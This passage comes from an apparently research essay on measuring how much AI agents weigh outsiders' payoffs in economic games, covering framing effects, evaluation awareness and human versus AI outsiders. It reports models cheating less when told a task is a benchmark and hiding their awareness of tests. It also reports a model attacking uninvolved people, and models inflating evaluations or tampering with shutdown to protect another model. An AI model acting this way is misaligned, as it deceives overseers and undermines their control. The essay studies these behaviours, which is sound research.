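The average was 0.349 across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models. Games about generosity and cooperation were the least stable. This is a problem for estimates of b, because the recipient in a dictator game is the closest to an outsider in this list.

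These distances may exaggerate the problem, because the measure can count a small shift in the predictions as heavily as a large one. Dong and colleagues also checked how much better they could predict choices from the story and payoffs together than from the payoffs alone. Adding the story raised the share of variation explained by only 7.6 percentage points when models answered directly and 3.4 points when they reasoned first. But this check mainly detects stories that push all choices up or down. It could miss a story that changes b, which measures how strongly the model responds to someone's payoff.

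Reasoning before answering reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but increased the distance in the ultimatum game and, slightly, in the dictator game. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had distances of only 0.05 to 0.13 in the lottery, the beauty contest and the games with a payoff table. Those results don't show whether its generosity is equally stable.

### When the story adds a moral reason

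Moral stories have a large effect on cooperation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoralSim, a set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with either a neutral description or a moral story. In one story, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. In another, rival AI companies can gain customers by violating users' privacy. In the third, rival manufacturers can use a cheaper process that harms the environment. The models received no explicit goal and played against scripted partners that always cooperated or always defected.

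| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models in MoralSim cooperated more in the moral stories, and the average cooperation rate rose from 17% to 41%. Wording may not explain the whole increase, because the stories also add people and things that could be harmed. For example, users who lose their privacy have no payoff in points, but an agent that cares about everyone would still count their loss. MoralSim can't separate this concern from a reaction to moral language, because its prompts introduce the possible harm and the moral language together.

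Concern for outsiders probably doesn't explain most of the increase. For most models, cooperation was highest in the contract story, which has no outsiders, and lowest in the privacy story, where users are the victims. Backmann and colleagues point out that the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the privacy story, which may explain the difference. Cooperation also benefits the other player in every story, so a coalition maximizer would have a reason to cooperate even if it didn't care about users or the environment.

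Smaller changes in wording had much less effect. When the researchers paraphrased two of the prompts, the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. An experimenter who tests only paraphrases could therefore conclude that wording doesn't affect a model's choices, even though a new story would change them.

### Recognizing the game or the test

A model might also recognize the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several open models kept cooperating more than people did, even when the strategic situation changed. Its results suggest that hiding the game's name doesn't necessarily fix this. Recall is a smaller worry in unfamiliar games. When Zeng and Rudzicz asked their twelve models to describe the two games they studied, none described the versions used in the study.

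It is harder to stop a model from suspecting a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. *Value Leakage* (2026) similarly found that, in a betting task involving donations, most models' own values influenced their answers much less when the models were told that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behavior.

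Even mentioning an evaluator can change a model's decision. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted Zeng and Rudzicz's neutrally described private channel when the prompt mentioned no evaluator, but never when it mentioned one, even when the researchers told it that the evaluator couldn't see its decision.

A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that what models represent internally about being tested only partly matches what they write.

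A model that suspects it is being tested may not always act more kindly. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that an automated judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's report gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

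This kind of doubt can lower an estimate of b, as doubts about future users could. If a model weights an outsider's points at half its own but assigns only a 20% probability to the outsider existing, it will act as though b were 0.1, unless it assigns the same probability to its own points being real.

A model can look more prosocial than it is if it behaves better in runs it treats as tests. Suppose it would normally spare the outsider in 10% of runs when the loss is small and 90% when it is large. If it treats 60% of runs as tests, and always spares the outsider in those, the rates become 64% and 96%. The model then spares the outsider more often on average, but the size of the loss makes much less difference to its choices.

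### Varying the harm and the wording separately

To separate these explanations, an experimenter can vary the outsider's loss and the outsider's description independently. Take the choice from the previous section, in which option A pays the model and its partner 10 points each and option B pays them 8 each. Choosing A also causes a loss of 0, 2 or 20 points, and the experimenter describes that loss in one of three ways:

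- **No outsider.** The points come off a counter, and nobody receives what is on it.
- **Neutral.** Participant C starts with 50 points and loses the stated amount.
- **Victim.** The payoffs are the same, but the prompt adds that C is an innocent bystander who becomes a victim in some rounds of the game.

Each model faces all nine combinations in separate conversations. We include the counter because stating a person's loss requires mentioning the person. The versions in which C loses nothing show whether the model reacts to C's presence alone. In the table, each group of three letters gives the choices at losses of 0, 2 and 20. The first three agents listed below the selfish agent and coalition maximizer value their partner's points as much as their own.

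| Agent | No outsider | Neutral | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent or coalition maximizer | A, A, A | A, A, A | A, A, A |
| Total-welfare maximizer | A, A, A | A, A, B | A, A, B |
| Agent that refuses to harm outsiders | A, A, A | A, B, B | A, B, B |
| Agent with b = 0.1 under neutral wording and b = 1 under victim wording | A, A, A | A, A, A | A, A, B |
| Agent that reacts to the word "victim" | A, A, A | A, A, A | B, B, B |
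| Agent that reacts to any mention of an outsider | A, A, A | B, B, B | B, B, B |
| Agent that avoids any stated loss | A, B, B | A, B, B | A, B, B |

A model that responds to the outsider's payoff switches from A to B as C's loss grows, and it switches at the same loss under both descriptions of C. If a model responds only to the wording, its choice depends on the description and not on the size of the loss, so it may give up points to protect C even when C loses nothing.

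Real models will probably do some of both, so the experimenter should estimate the two effects together. For the versions with C, we can extend the logit model from the previous section:

log(P(B)/P(A)) = β × [(b + dV) × h + m + wV − 2 − 2a]

Here h is C's loss, and V is 1 if the prompt calls C a victim and 0 if it doesn't. The weight b applies under neutral wording, and the victim wording adds d to it. The terms m and w are reactions to C's presence and to the victim wording that don't depend on the loss. All of these are measured in the model's own points, so if w is 5, the word "victim" influences the choice as much as 5 extra points for the model would. As before, the two insiders' payoffs also have to vary separately.

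Comprehension checks matter most when C loses nothing, because a model that mistakenly thinks C will lose points could choose B out of concern for C. After the model has chosen, the experimenter should ask how many points each participant gets under A and B. Of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, nearly all left out such questions, and only four reported how often models gave invalid answers. If a model refuses to answer more often when the prompt contains the word "victim", dropping those refusals would hide part of the effect of the wording.

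Each description also needs many versions, because repeating a single prompt many times can give a precise but misleading rate. In one of Zeng and Rudzicz's tests, Claude Opus 5 accepted an unfair offer 20% of the time when told that an evaluator could see its decision. The reported spread across the five prompt versions implies that it accepted all ten offers under one version and none under the other four.

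Stating in half of the prompts that the choice is a test would show whether an open announcement changes b. It wouldn't show how much the model already suspected, so a small effect might mean either that being tested doesn't affect the model's choices or that it had already guessed.

### Is a reaction to wording part of the agent's character?

One could object that this design ignores a response that matters in practice, since agents at work also read morally loaded text, such as customer complaints, company policies and warnings from colleagues. An agent that protects people whenever someone calls them victims will protect some people. Loaded wording can also carry information. Calling someone defenceless may suggest that a loss would hurt them more than the points show, and an agent that cares about welfare should take that into account.

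Dong and colleagues argue for a stricter standard. If the best behavior in each situation is unique and depends only on the payoffs, an agent that behaves well must make the same choices in every story with the same payoffs. This conclusion follows from their assumptions, but someone still has to decide which details are irrelevant to the payoffs. Changing "Participant 365" to "Employee 47" seems harmless, but changing "a competitor" to "a patient" may give the agent a reason to act differently.

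I agree with the objection that researchers should report the response to loaded wording instead of treating it as an error. But they should report it separately from b, because the people an agent could harm often can't count on anyone to describe them as victims. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone offering an agent a way to cheat has no reason to call it unfair. For those cases, the weight under neutral wording is more useful. Also, if an agent reacts strongly to the word "victim", anyone could use the word to get it to give up a good deal.

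## Do AI agents treat human outsiders differently from AI outsiders?

A prompt can specify what kind of outsider a model might harm as well as how serious the harm is. So far, b has been a single weight for every outsider, which works only if the agent treats all outsiders alike. A pricing agent might protect human customers and overcharge AI agents that shop on people's behalf, or it might favor other AI systems at people's expense. We therefore need two weights, one for people and one for AI systems.

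Nobody appears to have estimated both in a game with a passive outsider. Several studies measure something related.

### How models treat other models

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether models look after one another. They define welfare regard as a tendency to weigh how an action could help or harm others for their own sake, whether or not they are useful to anyone. The tests can detect only behaviour that looks like welfare regard, since a model might comfort a struggling colleague out of habit.

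Five models each played several roles across seven environments. As a manager, the model saw a reviewer insult an AI system working under it. As a coworker, it could give up its place in a queue for computing time. As a researcher, it had to design an experiment that might distress another model. The other four environments were two more coworker situations, a peer struggling with a proof, and a monitor reading a hostile conversation.

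Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent welfare regard most often, at 38% of the time on average. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 followed in that order, at 27% to 32%. The order changed a lot between environments. For example, Grok almost never comforted anyone but was the most willing to give up its place in the queue.

These are actions rather than stated preferences, but only some required a sacrifice. A model that gives up computing time may miss its own deadline, while one that sends a kind message gives up almost nothing. The ranking combines both kinds of action, so it isn't a ranking of welfare weights.

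The recipient was another AI model in all seven environments, so the results can't show whether Claude would have done more or less for a person. They do show that the recipient's label matters. In one coworker environment, Claude gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Even a single weight for all AI outsiders may therefore be too simple.

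### Direct comparisons with people

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison between human and AI outsiders. The researchers put 64 LLM agents into two arbitrary groups and had each agent divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 splits. When everyone was an AI agent, the agents favoured members of their own group. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, this favouritism disappeared, but it could return if the agents doubted that the others were really human.

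The human label therefore seems to have helped members of the other group. But the experiment had no humans in the allocator's own group, so the equal split in the second version could come from two biases cancelling out, one in favor of humans and one in favor of the allocator's own group. The allocators also gave up nothing, so their choices can show how they weighed one recipient against another but not what they would sacrifice for either.

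In some experiments, agents do have to give something up, though only imaginary money. Cassel and colleagues cite *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports that most LLM agents in trust games sent less money to AI partners than to human ones. A partner in a trust game can send money back, so an agent may send less to an AI because it expects less in return. Using a passive outsider would rule out this explanation, because the outsider can't return anything.

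*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares how models treat people and AI systems, using AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset of 3,000 written dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A separate model identified the values behind each action and whether each value concerned a human or an AI. The researchers then ranked 16 values by how often the tested models chose the actions each value supported.

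On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned AI systems, and privacy ranked 5.9 places higher. Communication ranked 6.3 places higher when it concerned AI systems, and truthfulness 3.8 places higher. More capable models ranked the values more similarly for humans and AI systems.

That similarity doesn't establish equal concern, because an agent could rank the 16 values in the same order for both targets and still care a hundred times more about people. Chiu and colleagues call the choices revealed preferences because the models choose actions instead of naming their values. But the actions are hypothetical and the models lose nothing by choosing them, so the study measures how models rank values, not whether they would give something up to act on them.

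### Exchange rates between human and AI wellbeing

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and required an answer of A or B. They estimated a utility for each outcome from many such answers, then used the utilities to calculate exchange rates in quality-adjusted life years. A quality-adjusted life year normally means a year of life in full health. GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

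These are stated choices, and the calculation can turn a mild preference into a large exchange rate. The researchers assumed that the utility of giving someone N units is

s × ln(N) + t

where s measures how strongly the model responds to quantity and t how much it favours that recipient. If two recipients have the same s and their values of t differ by g, one unit for the favoured recipient is worth e^(g/s) units for the other. With g = 0.7, the exchange rate is about 2 when s is 1 and about 10 when s is 0.3. A model that pays little attention to quantities can therefore appear to value one recipient ten times as much as another.

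The question is also ambiguous because it presents the options as observations about the world and doesn't specify that choosing one recipient means the other gets nothing. A model might compare the options as two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to help.

Another problem is that a model's apparent preferences can depend on whether it is forced to choose. *Utility Engineering* also reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated that comparison with and without a neutral answer. GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair of countries when it could, but a hierarchy reappeared without that option. The model still may not be impartial, since it may have learned that the neutral answer is the acceptable one.

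*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models and again compared groups of people. Neither follow-up tested exchange rates between people and AI systems, so they are evidence about the method more than about that particular result.

A stated preference also matters less if it doesn't affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated seven models' preferences from forced choices, and the estimates predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Blind judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

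The models could have written better texts. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8% of the time. Some outcomes did affect the models' writing, which got worse when winning would fund something harmful. The outcomes in the main test involved countries, religions, animals and policies rather than AI wellbeing, but the finding is still a good reason not to use GPT-4o's exchange rates to predict what it would do to a person.

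### A preference for AI-written text

Models may disadvantage people without weighing anyone's welfare. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model.

| Item, with AI text by GPT-4 | Models chose the AI text | Human judges chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
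| Academic paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

The human figures are rough, because only 13 people took part. The prompts didn't reveal who had written each description or mention that anyone would gain from being chosen. The experiment therefore measures how the model chooses between texts when neither choice makes it worse off.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found no clear sign that each model prefers its own writing most of all. We might expect such a preference if the models were loyal to their own kind. A model's own text gained an estimated 1.9 percentage points beyond what its general appeal predicted (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). A shared taste for a certain style fits the data better than loyalty to oneself.

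People who write their own advertisements could still lose sales. But an agent with this preference might give up many points to protect a person if it knew its choice would hurt them.

### The same game with three labels

The missing experiment needs only a small change to the earlier choice between option A (the model and its partner get 10 points each, and the outsider loses h) and option B (they get 8 points each, and the outsider loses nothing). The prompt would describe the outsider as a person, as an AI agent or as "Participant C", and everything else would stay the same.

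In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with partners labelled as human, as a rule-based AI or as a language model, and the label affected how often they cooperated. Those labels described a partner who could respond, whereas in games with outsider payoffs they would describe an outsider who can't.

The table gives the loss at which each agent switches from A to B if it values its partner fully. The last column applies if the agent thinks an unspecified outsider is equally likely to be a person or an AI.

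| Agent | Person | AI agent | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition maximizer | Never | Never | Never |
| Weight of 1 on both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight of 1 on people, 0.2 on AI agents | 4 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Weight of 0.2 on people, 1 on AI agents | 20 | 4 | 6.7 |

The last two agents have opposite priorities but switch at the same point when the outsider is unspecified, so a test that never identifies the outsider can't distinguish them.

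With this design, we can compare the weights an agent gives the two outsiders (b) even if we don't know the weight it gives its partner (a). The agent switches when h reaches (2 + 2a)/b. The numerator is the same for both outsiders, so it cancels when we divide one switching point by the other. An agent that switches at 5 for a person and 20 for an AI therefore gives the person four times as much weight.

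The partner's label should vary too, because collusion against people would involve AI systems working together. Suppose an agent gives every AI a weight of 1 and every person a weight of 0.5:

| Partner | Outsider is a person | Outsider is an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 8 | 4 |
| Person | 6 | 3 |

This agent tolerates twice as much harm to people as to AI agents, with either partner. If the ratio were 2 with a human partner and 5 with an AI partner, fixed weights couldn't explain it. The agent would favour AI systems even more when it worked with one, which is the pattern to look for in a test of collusion.

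The model also has to believe the labels. If it doubts that an outsider exists, it will appear to give that outsider less weight, so a model that doubted only the human outsider would seem to favour AI systems. Researchers should use real recipients where they can, and ask the model afterwards whom it thought its choice would affect.

### What does an AI outsider lose?

The hardest part of the design is making the payoffs equal for human and AI outsiders, because a person who loses 20 points can lose real money at the end of the experiment, while an AI agent may lose nothing it could have used or enjoyed.

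If the agent thinks that each point benefits an AI outsider v times as much as it benefits a person, it will act as though its weight on the AI's points were b × v. An agent that cares fully about AI systems but thinks points hardly benefit them (b = 1, v = 0.1) therefore behaves just like one that thinks points benefit them as much as they benefit people but cares little about them (b = 0.1, v = 1).

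Claude's behaviour shows signs of the first attitude. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design experiments on 66 open models and found that it voiced more concern about larger ones (rank correlation 0.86). In one case, it reasoned that lying to a model with half a billion parameters "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". That could be a judgement about which systems can be harmed, or a convenient excuse. Such a judgement explains the label results less well, because it is hard to see why computing resources should matter so much more to Opus 4.8 than to GPT-5.5.

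Choosing a different payoff removes some of the ambiguity.

| What the outsider loses | What a lower weight on the AI outsider could mean |
|---|---|
| Points, with no further explanation | Indifference, or a belief that points don't matter to an AI |
| Money for a person, whom the AI outsider merely represents | A bias based on the label, since a person loses either way |
| Computing time needed to finish a puzzle that nobody else needs solved | Indifference, or a belief that an unfinished puzzle doesn't matter to an AI |

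The second version is the clearest test of bias, but it can't measure concern for the AI itself. It also matters in practice, as in Cassel and colleagues' example of a lending agent that treats some customers' AI agents better than others', which is unfair to the customers. The third version makes the loss concrete for both outsiders, though whether an AI is worse off for failing to finish is still an open question.

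Researchers can test whether beliefs about AI welfare explain the gap between the two weights by adding a sentence that tells the model to assume a lost point is equally bad for the AI outsider and for a person. If the gap closes, those beliefs probably caused it. If it remains, the model either cares less about AI systems or does not accept the assumption.

No one can yet measure AI welfare directly. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behavior. The two matched better in some models and conditions than in others, and the researchers remained unsure whether they had measured welfare.

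### Is equal treatment the right benchmark?

A total-welfare maximizer counts every payoff equally, but someone has to decide what counts as a payoff, and philosophers and scientists disagree about whether AI systems have welfare. Among the researchers Cassel and colleagues cite, Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, while Robert Long and co-authors see a realistic possibility that AI systems will soon matter morally. If an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a loss would hurt an AI outsider as much as a person, and that it would otherwise do no harm, then by its own standards it should give that loss a tenth of the weight of the same loss to a person, rather than equal weight.

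The problem is worse because an operator can start a thousand copies of an AI agent in minutes. If each copy counted as much as a person, whoever ran the most copies could outweigh everyone else.

People also hold humans and machines to different norms. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) found that people judged offers in a dictator game less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. But the finding is about machines that divide money, so it is little evidence of what we owe to machines that receive it.

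There is also a case for giving AI outsiders real weight. If they can be harmed, an agent that ignores them could do a lot of damage, since AI systems increasingly deal with one another. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to bring to other AI systems the same "core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans". The same values can still lead an agent to give humans and AIs different weights if the facts about them differ.

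Favouring AI systems over people is more worrying. Developers often use one model to check another's work, and a monitor that gave more weight to the other model's welfare than to that of the people at risk might not report problems. Cassel and colleagues cite experiments by Yujin Potter and co-authors in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluations or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. Cassel and colleagues stress that nobody has established a link between welfare regard and collusion in current models.

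An agent without favouritism could still interfere with oversight. Developers rely on shutting down, confining and modifying AI systems to keep them under control, but these measures might harm an AI's welfare, if it has any. An agent that gave such harms full weight might resist the measures out of impartial concern. The labelled game wouldn't reveal this, because its outsiders lose points and nobody is trying to supervise them.

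The game is better at detecting partiality. An agent may give AI outsiders less weight because it reasonably doubts that they can be harmed. But that doubt doesn't justify sparing an AI that represents a person while taking the same money from a person directly, since a person bears the loss in both cases.
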